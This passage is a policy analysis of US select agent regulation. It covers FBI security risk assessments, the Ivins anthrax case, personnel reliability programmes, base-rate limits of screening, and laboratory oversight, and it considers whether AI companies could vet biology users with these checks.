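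Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*, someone found to be a restricted person has 180 days to appeal in writing and must state the facts supporting the appeal. They remain restricted while the appeal continues. The secretary's decision is final within the government, and they can then challenge it only in court.

An appeal against one of the nine automatic grounds is hard to win. The technician could show that the FBI had confused her with someone else or that a court had expunged her conviction, but showing that she was harmless would not help, because the rule does not allow the secretary to approve a restricted person. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, four people appealed in 2024 and all four lost.

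An applicant who appeals a refusal based on suspicion may never see the evidence. The secretary may consider information without showing it to her if disclosure could compromise national security or a police investigation. A court may do the same, though it can have the government give her an edited document or a summary that she can respond to.

### Eighteen people in a year

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held approval to handle select agents. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, who did not get access. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one came under the mental health category. From 2015 to 2023, the FBI identified between 10 and 30 restricted persons a year. As of July 2026, the 2024 annual report was the latest the programme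 had listed.

The 18 refusals were about 0.4 per cent of all refusals and approvals. This rate is approximate because the 4,210 approvals include renewals by people who had passed before and people approved at more than one laboratory. The rate among newcomers is probably higher. If a third of the 8,902 holders renewed during the year, about 1,200 approvals would remain for everyone else. Even if all 18 refusals were in that group, its refusal rate would be about 1.5 per cent. From the start of the checks to July 2024, the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 restricted persons, a similarly low rate of 0.6 per cent.

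These figures cover only the nine automatic categories, so the 18 would not necessarily include anyone officials refused in 2024 because of a suspected link to terrorism.

Timing may also explain some of the 18 cases. The annual report gives only a total for people unlawfully in the country, so some of those seven could have been researchers whose laboratories sent the form before the researchers had arrived.

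One explanation for so few refusals is that people who would fail are deterred from applying. The form lists what disqualifies an applicant, and lying on it can lead to prison. Employers probably screen out others, since they choose whom to hire and put forward and have no reason to spend weeks on someone whose visa has expired. Serious convictions are far more common among American adults than six in about 4,200, which suggests that some such filtering happens before applications reach the FBI.

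The third possibility is that the people the check was designed to stop seldom apply. If one applicant in 10,000 wanted a pathogen in order to hurt people, then at the 2024 volume the FBI would see such an applicant about once every two and a half years, and might find nothing in the records. Even a perfect check would then produce almost no relevant refusals, about the same number as a useless one.

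The published statistics are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Measuring deterrence would require a count of the people who gave up a job or changed their research after reading the form. To learn whether the check stops dangerous people, someone would have to find out what the people it refused had intended, and the annual report does not include that information. The 18 refusals show that the FBI applies the categories, but not that it turned away 18 would-be attackers. The small number of refusals also does not show that the check is pointless.

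### What records leave out

A records search can find only events that officials have recorded. It cannot detect a plan to misuse a pathogen that someone has told nobody about, or predict a first offence. The discretionary grounds reach a little further because they cover suspicion as well as conviction, but some agency must already have noticed the person.

The assessment can miss much drug use, even though the law disqualifies unlawful users. Millions of Americans use marijuana, many of them lawfully under state law, and all of them would count as unlawful users under the federal rule. The FBI restricted three people for drug use in 2024. Laboratory workers may well use less marijuana than other people, but analysts can't see private use that never led to an arrest or a failed test. An applicant who denies using drugs and has never had trouble with the police will usually pass.

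Coverage is also uneven between countries. A foreign conviction bars an applicant just as an American one does, but the only foreign police and court records named in the FBI's slides are Canadian. For a scientist who grew up in Germany or India, the check for earlier convictions may depend largely on the applicant's own answer. Immigration officials may have looked into that history before issuing a visa, which helps, but they were deciding whether to admit the scientist to the country, not whether to allow access to select agents.

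Continuous monitoring lets the FBI learn of an arrest sooner, but it does not detect behaviour that never leads to an arrest, such as growing resentment of an employer or a sudden interest in agents outside the person's own project. Colleagues are better placed to notice such behaviour.

### Objections to the categories

The categories are based partly on people's status. An Iranian scientist on a temporary visa may not handle a select agent, whatever her record, but an Iranian colleague with permanent residence may. Someone a court committed to a psychiatric hospital at 19 is still barred at 50 unless the law no longer treats the commitment as valid. A conviction for tax fraud counts as much as one for assault. These facts are weak evidence of whether a person would release a pathogen.

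*Science Under Siege*, a report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on the government's treatment of science after the attacks of September 2001, argues that security measures drove away or angered thousands of talented foreign students who would otherwise have been glad to study in America. The ACLU blamed the prospect of surveillance by American security agencies for a sharp fall in foreign applications to universities. That claim concerns all the security measures of those years, so it is poor evidence about the effect of the select agent checks. The ACLU also accepted that some regulation of biological agents can be justified.

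Defenders of the categories can argue that nobody has a right to handle anthrax, and that a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. Fixed categories also give applicants some protection, because an official who must point to a conviction or an expired visa has less room to act on prejudice than one who may refuse anybody who seems untrustworthy. The FBI's definitions prevent some of the harshest results, since people can seek psychiatric help voluntarily without losing access, and a pardon lifts the bar imposed by a conviction.

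The reply is stronger for some categories than for others. A bar on members of terrorist organisations needs little defence. The nationality bar is harder to justify. Officials can already use the discretionary grounds to refuse anyone whom an agency reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power, so the nationality bar mainly affects people whom no agency suspects. Its supporters could answer that a hostile government can pressure a citizen abroad through family still living at home, and that no database would record the threat.

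The annual report does not count people who were deterred from applying, so the 18 refusals do not measure the full burden. Nobody was restricted in 2024 under the nationality category, quite possibly because people in that position know the rule and do not apply. If deterrence keeps out dangerous applicants, it also keeps out harmless ones.

The consent form raises a separate privacy concern because it is much broader than the statute. The statute directs the Attorney General to search databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether someone is in a listed category. The form lets the Justice Department collect any information relevant to an applicant's suitability and pass results to law enforcement and intelligence bodies. Applicants may decline, but the FBI warns that refusing to provide information may affect the application, and people whose jobs depend on access have little choice.

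### Whether an AI company could use the assessment

An AI company cannot ask the FBI to run this check on its users. The statute provides for registered laboratories to submit only the names of people who need to handle listed agents, and an AI model is not a listed agent. If an AI company opened a registered laboratory, it could submit the names of staff who worked there, but not the name of a biologist who only wanted fuller answers from its model. The "sole purpose" clause also limits the Attorney General's search to the select agent categories.

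The company could not obtain an existing result through official channels either. The regulation lets an approved person ask the government to share their status with another organisation, but only if that organisation is also registered. The consent form lets the Justice Department disclose results to private organisations to help decide whether the applicant should have access to select agents, but that purpose does not cover decisions about access to an AI model.

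The law on the FBI's ordinary criminal records does not offer AI companies an obvious alternative either. The U.S. Code's *Funds for exchange of identification records* allows the FBI to exchange these records with federally chartered or insured banks and, where a state or tribal statute authorises it, with state, tribal and local officials for employment and licensing. It does not name AI companies as recipients. A user could request a copy of their own FBI record and show it to the company, but the copy would not include the results of the immigration, terrorism and classified searches that make up much of the assessment.

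An AI company could instead rely on an approval that a biologist already holds. She could tell the company about it, and her laboratory could apparently confirm it, because the U.S. Code's limits on public disclosure apply to federal agencies. The company would then know that a registered laboratory had found she had a legitimate need for access to select agents and that the FBI had found nothing that barred her from it. But it would have to take the laboratory's word, because the same limits prevent agencies from releasing records that reveal which laboratory holds which agent.

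An AI company relying on such an approval might also go on trusting a user months after the approval had ended. When a laboratory ends someone's access, its responsible official must tell the programme immediately, and must tell any other laboratory the person is visiting, but no one has a similar duty to tell an AI company.

Even with reliable updates, the approval would cover few of the people who want AI help with biology. Fewer than 9,000 people hold one. A biologist who designs vaccines on a computer or studies an unlisted virus has no reason to seek it, and scientists abroad cannot apply until they enter the United States. An AI company could accept an approval as one credential among several, but requiring it would shut out most legitimate biologists. To open the check to them, Congress would have to change who may submit names and what the FBI may search for. It would also have to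 decide who should judge whether a biologist needs access, which the registered laboratory now does before the FBI receives a name.

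## Screening for reliability after the 2001 anthrax letters

In a security risk assessment, FBI analysts look for facts that officials have already recorded, such as a conviction or an expired visa. A laboratory that judges a technician's reliability has to predict whether she will handle a dangerous agent carefully and honestly next year, perhaps during a divorce or after losing two years of work to a failed project. No database contains the answer, so managers have to weigh references, past conduct, health and the impressions of colleagues, and two sensible managers may weigh them differently.

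People also change, so a judgement made at hiring goes out of date. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a study for the White House's homeland security staff, treats screening before access and monitoring afterwards as separate tasks. It points out that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed their screening.

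A personnel reliability programme is a continuing system of checks, reporting and supervision. The United States first used such programmes for work on nuclear and chemical weapons. Pressure to extend them to biology grew in August 2008, when the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland and had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines. Unlike Larry Wayne Harris, he did not need to lie about his credentials, because his job included producing and looking after anthrax spores. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that by 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to conclude that the spores in the letters descended from a flask that Ivins kept. They then examined everyone else who had had access to the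 flask and ruled them all out.

The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. In the days before each mailing, Ivins worked alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends. He had not kept such hours before, did not keep them afterwards, and could not give investigators a convincing reason for them. He had feared that his vaccine programme would close, and it revived after the attacks. The sender had used a postbox outside a building that housed a college sorority. Ivins had been obsessed with that sorority for decades and had twice burgled its houses. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

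The FBI asked the National Research Council for an independent review of its science. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility investigators had not rigorously explored. The reviewers also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill the sender needed, although the Justice Department had ruled out other people partly for lack of ability. They took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not assess his emails, laboratory hours or the rest of the criminal investigation. The circumstantial evidence is still substantial, but the case against him depends on it more than the Justice Department suggested.

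### The warning signs

In 2009 federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered a review of Ivins's mental health history. The nine-member Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, published its findings in March 2011. According to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011), the panel concluded that Ivins's decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. It also concluded that only an involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented him from carrying out a mass shooting.

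The panel faulted the Army as well as Ivins. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour. According to Good Morning America, the panel wrote that information about this behaviour was "readily available in the medical record".

Colleagues could have noticed some of the signs too. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins's emails from the time of the attacks showed serious psychological problems. A few months later he tested his building for anthrax without permission and found contamination only in the area where he worked. He cleaned his office and laboratory and did not report the contamination.

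A records check would have missed nearly all of this. Ivins still had an office at the institute in late 2007, more than four years after the FBI began its security risk assessments, so he presumably passed one. The burglaries would have barred him only if a prosecutor had charged him. The involuntary commitment might have barred him, but it came in 2008, almost seven years after the letters. His security clearance investigation should have revealed more, because clearance investigators consider psychological conditions and personal conduct. If the panel was right, the Army already had a way to discover the problem and failed to use it, so a further test would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result.

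The panel's members also knew whom the FBI blamed before they opened the file, an advantage no laboratory manager has. They studied one man, so their findings cannot show how many people with similar histories work safely in similar laboratories. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of them believed that a profile of a bioterrorist exists. But they thought Ivins's history offered "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" of his guilt, NPR (2011) reported.

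Earlier in the investigation, plausible signs had misled people. Many told the FBI they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute and had access to the same strain of anthrax. In 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats inhaled anthrax, but he also had a persistent infection for which doctors prescribe it. By August 2002 the FBI's interest in him was widely known. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. If Ivins sent the letters, the people around him missed a real threat while others reported a false one. If he did not, then his warning signs were misleading too.

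### Why advisers opposed a national programme

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts who advise the US government, considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have to run a formal reliability programme. Its *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against it. The board thought Congress and the departments had already tightened the rules appropriately since 2001, and it found little evidence that further checks would identify a dangerous insider.

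The board also feared that intrusive vetting would harm research. Talented young scientists might choose other fields, and the work might move out of universities or out of the country. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely. The board doubted that a model from nuclear weapons would suit biology. Most select agents occur in nature, so even perfectly secure laboratories would remove only part of the risk. Most of the research is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities.

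Neither these predictions about scientists' careers nor the checks that the board rejected had been tested. NSABB also reached its view without a briefing on how the Army had vetted Ivins, because the investigation was still open. It relied in part on the fact that fewer than 1 per cent of applicants failed the FBI's check, which it took as a sign that laboratories were already weeding out unsuitable people. The National Research Council looked at similar figures, 192 refusals among 31,349 applications, and concluded that the check could equally have been too lax.

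NSABB tried to work out what a good programme would measure. It listed six desirable traits:

- no serious criminal convictions;
- no ties to terrorism;
- no history of scientific or professional misconduct;
- emotional stability and sound judgement;
- a positive attitude to safety and security;
- no vulnerability to coercion.

The FBI's check already covers the first two. The board found some of the others extremely hard to measure objectively, and it could not say whether someone who lacked them was more likely to misuse a pathogen.

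NSABB debated psychological tests at length. A battery of tests often detects major mental illness, and employers use them to select airline pilots and nuclear plant workers. But the board judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect malevolent intent this way. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion, citing a research review that found terrorists in prison were no more likely to be mentally ill than the general population. A psychological test might have flagged Ivins, but it could easily miss an attacker who acted for a cause.

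Credit checks have a simpler rationale, since someone deep in debt might sell access to a pathogen. But it is hard to decide how much debt is too much when the applicants include graduate students with large loans and foreign scientists with no American credit history. Motives also change over time, and credit checks designed around the spies of the 1980s would have been a poor guide to later ones. The National Research Council reported an analysis of about 170 Americans who had spied against their country. Money was the sole motive for 74 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent, or one person, of those who began after 1990.

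The two bodies differed somewhat on drug testing. The National Research Council found too little evidence that routine testing would reduce the threat from insiders, but suggested the government could consider it for people who handle the most dangerous agents. NSABB preferred to let each laboratory decide whether to test, partly because the law may protect people who seek treatment for addiction.

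*Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (2011), from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, mostly recommends ordinary good management. Employers should speak to a candidate's current supervisor rather than rely on letters of recommendation, and should ask directly about past conduct. Staff should know what behaviour to report and to whom. A worker going through a bad period should be able to step back from select agents temporarily without stigma. The board had heard from a representative of the panel that studied Ivins, but it still advised against the general use of mental health assessments, drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs.

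NSABB held the formal tests to a stricter standard than its own proposals. It rejected the tests because nobody had shown that they find dangerous insiders, yet its confidence in engaged leadership rested mainly on the opinions of people it had consulted. The stricter standard is partly justified, because a laboratory risks little by telephoning a referee but can lose a good scientist if it misreads a personality test.

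### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires a second person to be physically present whenever anyone works in the laboratory. If the Justice Department's account is correct, Ivins needed hours alone with the equipment, which such a rule would have made much harder to get.

The rule nevertheless won little support at NSABB's public meeting in April 2009. People from institutions that had tried a version of it said it took a great deal of staff time, and smaller laboratories might not have enough approved people. In its later guidance, NSABB saw some value in having a second person present during risky tasks, such as work with animals, but warned that the rule might also cause accidents, since someone who feels she is keeping a colleague waiting may hurry. The board suggested that video cameras could sometimes replace the second person, and advised each laboratory to decide for itself.

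The National Research Council favoured a weaker rule, that no one works alone where a risk assessment calls for a second person. That person need only be in direct communication and able to arrange a rescue. The committee considered this a safety measure that helps security only indirectly. For security, it preferred electronic identity cards and records of who enters and leaves. Such records can prevent misuse only if somebody reviews them in time, and investigators worked out Ivins's unusual hours only years after the attacks.

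### The military's stricter programme

NSABB opposed a national requirement but recognised that some federal laboratories, notably those of the defence and energy departments, already ran formal programmes. In the Army's biological programme, as in its older nuclear and chemical ones, a designated official must certify that each person is reliable.

According to NSABB, a formal programme may involve a security clearance, interviews with people who know the applicant, a review of complete medical records, psychological and drug tests, a credit check and a polygraph. After approval, people typically face annual medical examinations, random drug tests and further psychological evaluations. They may also have to report their own problems and those of their colleagues, with penalties if they do not.

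These programmes began at institutions where staff were already used to classified work and strict security. Most universities have neither the clinicians to run regular psychological evaluations nor the legal and privacy arrangements to handle the results. A security clearance also typically takes months.

A strict programme can also discourage the honesty it depends on. A scientist who thinks she will lose her job if she admits to depression has a reason to hide it, and Ivins left his illness off his medical forms. The National Research Council therefore wanted workers to be able to seek help without ending their careers. It noted that industry normally returns people to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment. This approach works well for stress or addiction, but a manager who learns that someone has threatened colleagues can't handle the threat only through confidential counselling.

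### The present rule for Tier 1 agents

The government chose a middle course. Since 2013, the Code of Federal Regulations has required a suitability assessment of everyone with access to Tier 1 agents, the group judged most open to deliberate misuse. This assessment is in addition to the FBI's check and applies to universities and companies as well as government laboratories.

The laboratory must assess each person before granting access and for as long as they have it, and its written security plan must explain how. Workers must report incidents or conditions that could affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely with an agent or protect it from theft. The laboratory must train them in how to make these reports and what happens afterwards, and it must hold a yearly briefing on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour by insiders. Outside normal hours, only people specifically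 approved by the responsible official or a deputy may enter the laboratory or the storage area.

| | FBI security risk assessment | Tier 1 suitability assessment | Formal military programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The CDC or APHIS, on the FBI's finding | The laboratory | A designated certifying official |
| Main evidence | Criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records | Whatever the laboratory's own procedures specify | Background investigation, medical records, employment history |
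| Psychological and drug tests | None | Optional | Common |
| After approval | Alerts about arrests; renewal within three years | Continuing assessment, reports by workers and their colleagues, annual briefing | Periodic re-examination, supervision, reports by workers and their colleagues |

The regulations do not require any test or define a suitable person. One laboratory may use a psychological evaluation while another relies on references and an interview, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same scientist. Federal inspectors can check that a laboratory has procedures and follows them, but they cannot easily tell whether its judgements are right.

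On paper, the rule covers several of the failures in the Ivins case. His colleagues would have had a duty to report worrying behaviour, and he would have needed specific approval for his night work. But these requirements might not have stopped him. He was a senior scientist, and NSABB warned that students and junior researchers may be reluctant to report senior ones. A responsible official would probably have approved late hours for one of the country's leading anthrax researchers.

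### What studies have found

No published study appears to have measured whether reliability programmes prevent the misuse of pathogens. Such a study would be very hard to do because attacks by insiders are so rare that a laboratory with no programme would probably never suffer one. The National Research Council called for an independent, separately funded evaluation of the whole select agent programme because it didn't want policy to rest on "dueling anecdotes". NSABB suggested that laboratories look at intermediate results, such as whether reports from staff turn out to concern real problems or grudges. Those results would show whether a reporting system works as intended, but not whether it stops attacks.

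Employers use integrity tests, which contain questions about honesty and attitudes to theft, to predict which applicants will steal or perform badly. According to the National Research Council, reviews of published studies suggest that these predictions can be valid. But no research connected the scores with behaviour that matters for national security, and someone who would take office equipment might well refuse to help a terrorist. Tests can also make employers complacent, for example if an employer introduces one and then switches off its security cameras.

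Polygraphs performed worse. They can beat chance when an examiner asks about a specific event, but screening involves asking vague questions about a person's whole life and guessing what they will do. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph set to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A more lenient setting would cut the false alarms to about 40 but let 8 of the 10 spies pass. Even an inaccurate polygraph may deter some spies from applying or frighten others into confessing.

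The most encouraging evidence comes from case studies of espionage, workplace violence and other harm by insiders. The National Research Council concluded from them that few attackers act spontaneously and that most give signs beforehand, which untrained colleagues are likely to miss. This finding is the main argument for the training and reporting in the Tier 1 rule. Studies that start from known attackers can show how often attackers gave warning signs, but not how often harmless people show the same signs. Deciding how much weight to give a colleague's report requires both figures.

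Reporting also depends on trust. The US airline pilots' union runs a confidential committee to which pilots can report a colleague who seems unfit to fly. Trained union volunteers handle the cases and keep no written records, and airline managers support the arrangement. But the committee was designed to deal with stress and personal conflict, and pilots might be less willing to use it if a report could start a criminal investigation.

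### Rare intentions and false alarms

When very few people intend harm, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate screen are innocent. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 intends harm, and a screen catches 80 per cent of these people while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. All three numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The table applies them to the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents at the end of 2024, and to a million imaginary users of an AI model.

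| | Laboratory workers | AI users |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8,902 | 1,000,000 |
| People who intend harm | 0.9 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 0.7 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 445 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The fractions of a person are averages. This hypothetical workforce would most likely include one dangerous person or none, and the screen would flag about 445 innocent people either way.

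The share of correct flags is the same in both columns because a larger population has proportionally more guilty people and more innocent ones. If *p* is the proportion of people who intend harm, *s* the proportion of them that the screen catches, and *f* the proportion of innocent people it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The formula does not include the number of people screened. With the invented figures, the result is 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.049995), or about 0.0016.

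Someone the screen has flagged is about 16 times as likely to intend harm as the average person, but that only raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 626. For half of all flags to be correct, a screen that catches 80 per cent of people who intend harm would have to flag no more than about 8 innocent people in every 100,000. No psychological test or polygraph is close to that accurate.

The value of such a screen depends on what happens to the people it flags. If they all lost access permanently, the laboratories would dismiss about 5 per cent of their approved staff and have only about an even chance of catching anyone dangerous. If a flag led only to a closer look, a high rate of false alarms could be tolerable.

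Suppose a reviewer examines every flagged AI user, and again catches 80 per cent of the guilty and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the innocent. That would leave 64 guilty users and about 2,500 innocent ones, so 2.5 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. A second review with the same accuracy would leave 51 guilty and 125 innocent, so 29 per cent of the flags would be correct. If reviewing each user took ten minutes, the first round would take about 8,300 hours, roughly a year's work for four people. The same review of the laboratory workers would take one person less than two weeks.

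These figures are right only if each review's errors are independent of those at earlier stages. A reviewer who reads the same file used in the screen will probably repeat many of its errors, so a second stage needs new evidence, such as information from a call to an employer. Each stage also clears some guilty people. Of the original 100, the screen missed 20 and the two reviews cleared 29 more.

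Continuing observation can catch some of the people whom a first screen missed and some who became dangerous later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year colleagues notice something seriously wrong in 30 per cent of people who are planning harm and in 1 per cent of others. If each year is independent of the last, they would notice 66 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second within three years. This takes little extra effort in a laboratory, because the colleagues are already there and can often clear up a false alarm with a conversation.

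An AI developer has nobody in that position. It can observe what a user asks over several months, and it can respond to a suspicious request by withholding one answer or asking for more information. Both are far milder than ending a scientist's career. But it cannot see that a user has stopped sleeping or has begun to threaten people at work. It would have to depend on the user's employer, if there is one, being willing to report this.

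## The registered laboratory as custodian, and what the rules have cost and achieved

A scientist who passes the FBI's check may keep or work with plague bacteria only at a registered laboratory that has named her on its registration, and only for work that the government has approved there. If she joins a project at a second laboratory, that laboratory must also obtain approval for her. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 approved people held 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024.

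The argument's third premise is that someone holds the dangerous thing and can withhold it. For pathogens, the holder is one of the 230 registered organisations, which have legal duties as custodians.

### The duties of a registered laboratory

To register, an organisation lists the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. The CDC or APHIS inspects the site before issuing a certificate, which the organisation must normally renew at least every three years. A laboratory registered for anthrax cannot start work on ricin, or begin a new line of research on anthrax, until officials have approved an amendment. They approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 551 modified an existing description of work and 126 added a new one.

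The responsible official needs enough authority to make senior scientists comply, and must pass the FBI's check like everyone else. The official applies for amendments, keeps the list of approved staff up to date and reports accidents. The person in the post changes fairly often, and 46 of the amendments in 2024 dealt with such a change.

The agency in charge reviews and certifies each laboratory's security, biosafety and incident response plans, according to the Congressional Research Service. Laboratories have some freedom in how they meet the requirements. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, a guide based on the experience of a group of American biocontainment laboratories, describes its advice as one of several possible ways to comply.

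The inventory records what the laboratory has in long-term storage, where it is, and who has taken it out. Inventories work best for toxins, which staff can weigh. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a count of vials can show that one is missing but cannot rule out that someone has taken a little of the contents.

Before an agent moves between organisations, the sender and the recipient must get the programme's authorisation. The recipient must be registered for that agent, but the sender does not have to be. Of the 231 transfers approved in 2024, 75 came from unregistered senders. Most of these were imports, and the rest were agents that a laboratory had found in a diagnostic sample and could not keep.

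Anyone who has a select agent, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for some of its material. A release means an agent has exposed a worker or escaped its containment equipment. The programme reports every theft or loss to the FBI, even if the laboratory later finds the missing material.

### Inspections and penalties

Inspectors visit before registration, before each renewal and at least once in between, sometimes without warning. They examine the building, read the records and interview staff. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, 141 were mainly spot checks of the parts of a registration where officials thought problems were most likely.

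The laboratory then receives a report listing what it must correct. In its summary of inspection reports for 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 164 final reports, 88 per cent of them issued within its target of 30 working days. Nearly all the late ones followed the government shutdown that autumn. Twice that year, inspectors found a problem serious enough to require urgent action before the final report was ready.

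If a laboratory does not correct a breach, or the breach is serious, officials can take stronger measures. They can use these in any order, or several at once.

| Measure | When officials use it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated failings that pose no imminent danger; the laboratory volunteers | One laboratory joined and one continued from 2020 |
| Suspension of all or part of a registration | A breach endangers health, safety or farm products | None |
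| Revocation | The laboratory cannot or will not comply, or keeps failing | None |
| Referral for civil fines | Serious breaches | One laboratory, over its inventory and records |
| Notification of the FBI | Thefts, losses and other security problems, including possible crimes | 14 matters |

A laboratory that declines a corrective action plan has 30 days to fix the problem before it risks suspension or revocation. Suspension is a powerful threat because all work with the agent must stop at once.

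Apart from the select agent rules, the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. Most other federal requirements are conditions of a grant, so they largely do not apply to a privately funded laboratory that works only on unlisted microbes.

### What the 2024 figures can show

The 196 inspections amounted to nearly one for every registered laboratory, which shows that officials visit often. They are weaker evidence that inspectors focus on the riskiest activities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the select agent programme had never formally assessed which laboratory activities carried the most risk. Some experts and laboratory representatives worried that the programme's reviews did not concentrate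 on those activities.

The 231 approved transfers were half the 463 approved in 2015. Only 188 transfers took place during 2024, partly because laboratories cancelled 47 of those approved. These numbers show that laboratories use the official channel, but they exclude any vial that someone secretly removes. The annual report also counts approvals and not refusals, so readers cannot tell from it how strict the officials are.

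Laboratories reported nine losses. One recovered the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight to poor records, such as a vial that staff had used up or destroyed without updating the inventory. That explanation is probably right in most cases, but a careful theft can leave the same discrepancy as a record-keeping error. At best, the figure shows that someone checked the freezers against the inventories and noticed the differences.

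Nobody reported a theft that year, but that does not rule out a competent insider stealing a small amount. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, he took anthrax spores from his own laboratory in 2001 and no inventory revealed it.

Of the 273 releases, 190 came from unregistered laboratories. These are typically hospital or public health laboratories whose staff handle a patient's sample on an open bench and learn only later what was in it. Those 190 reports led to medical monitoring or treatment for 876 people, compared with 69 at registered laboratories, and nobody fell ill. The difference shows that much of the exposure to select agents happens outside the places that hold them on purpose. It does not prove that registration makes laboratories safer, because registered laboratories know what they are handling and can put on the right equipment first. Laboratories also sent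 the programme 1,484 reports in 2024 of agents identified in samples from patients, animals, plants and the environment.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, or about 0.7 a year. If such cases arise independently at that rate, about half of all years will have none, so the absence of suspensions in 2024 is no sign that laboratories have improved or that inspectors have become lenient.

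Accident counts also depend on what laboratories are asked to report. An earlier GAO report, *High-Containment Laboratories*, examined cases in which staff wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. The programme knew of 10 between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found 11 more. The true total is unknown, partly because the programme did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents on the reporting form.

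### Texas A&M and the duty to report

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in one of its laboratories. The bacterium that causes the disease, *Brucella*, was then a select agent, so the university should have told the CDC immediately. It reported the infection only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for its records. The group then revealed blood tests, which the university had also not reported, suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

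The CDC halted all the university's work with select agents in June 2007. Inspectors found further breaches that summer, including work with agents without approval. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, twice the maximum civil fine for a single violation by an organisation.

Self-reporting failed at Texas A&M. The rules required the university to report evidence against itself, and for more than a year it did not. Once the CDC knew, the penalties worked much as Congress had intended and were severe enough for other universities to notice. But the CDC learned of the infection because outsiders investigated. GAO concluded in 2008 and 2009 that oversight of high-containment laboratories, those built for the more dangerous pathogens, depended on self-policing.

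### Dugway and material that everyone thought was dead

GAO reported that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made 575 shipments of live anthrax bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. The laboratory had treated the bacteria to kill them and tested samples to confirm that they were dead. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live bacteria in a shipment it had received. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax as a result of the shipments.

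Once staff at Dugway had classed the bacteria as dead, the material was exempt from the other safeguards. Nobody had to authorise the transfers, and the recipients did not need to be registered or to have their staff checked by the FBI. For over a decade, the laboratory's own mistaken judgement that the material was harmless replaced all of those checks.

Extra rules did not help either. According to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, government agencies that work with select agents, including the Defense Department, had added their own stricter requirements for safety, security and tracking agents. Dugway had to follow these as well as the select agent rules. In 2017 the health and agriculture departments addressed part of the problem by requiring laboratories to validate their methods of killing an agent and to certify the result.

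This case is the most serious challenge to the third premise for pathogens, because a custodian can withhold only what it knows it has. The same weakness appeared in 2014, when the National Institutes of Health found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room, and again when the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had been sending a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011.

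### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing and might have been stolen. Dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it, saying the agents had pressured him into signing. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

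Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of 22, including lying to the FBI about the vials, and convicted him of 47. Forty-four of the convictions were about money, mostly his handling of payments for clinical trials, and three concerned a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required licence or an accurate label. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

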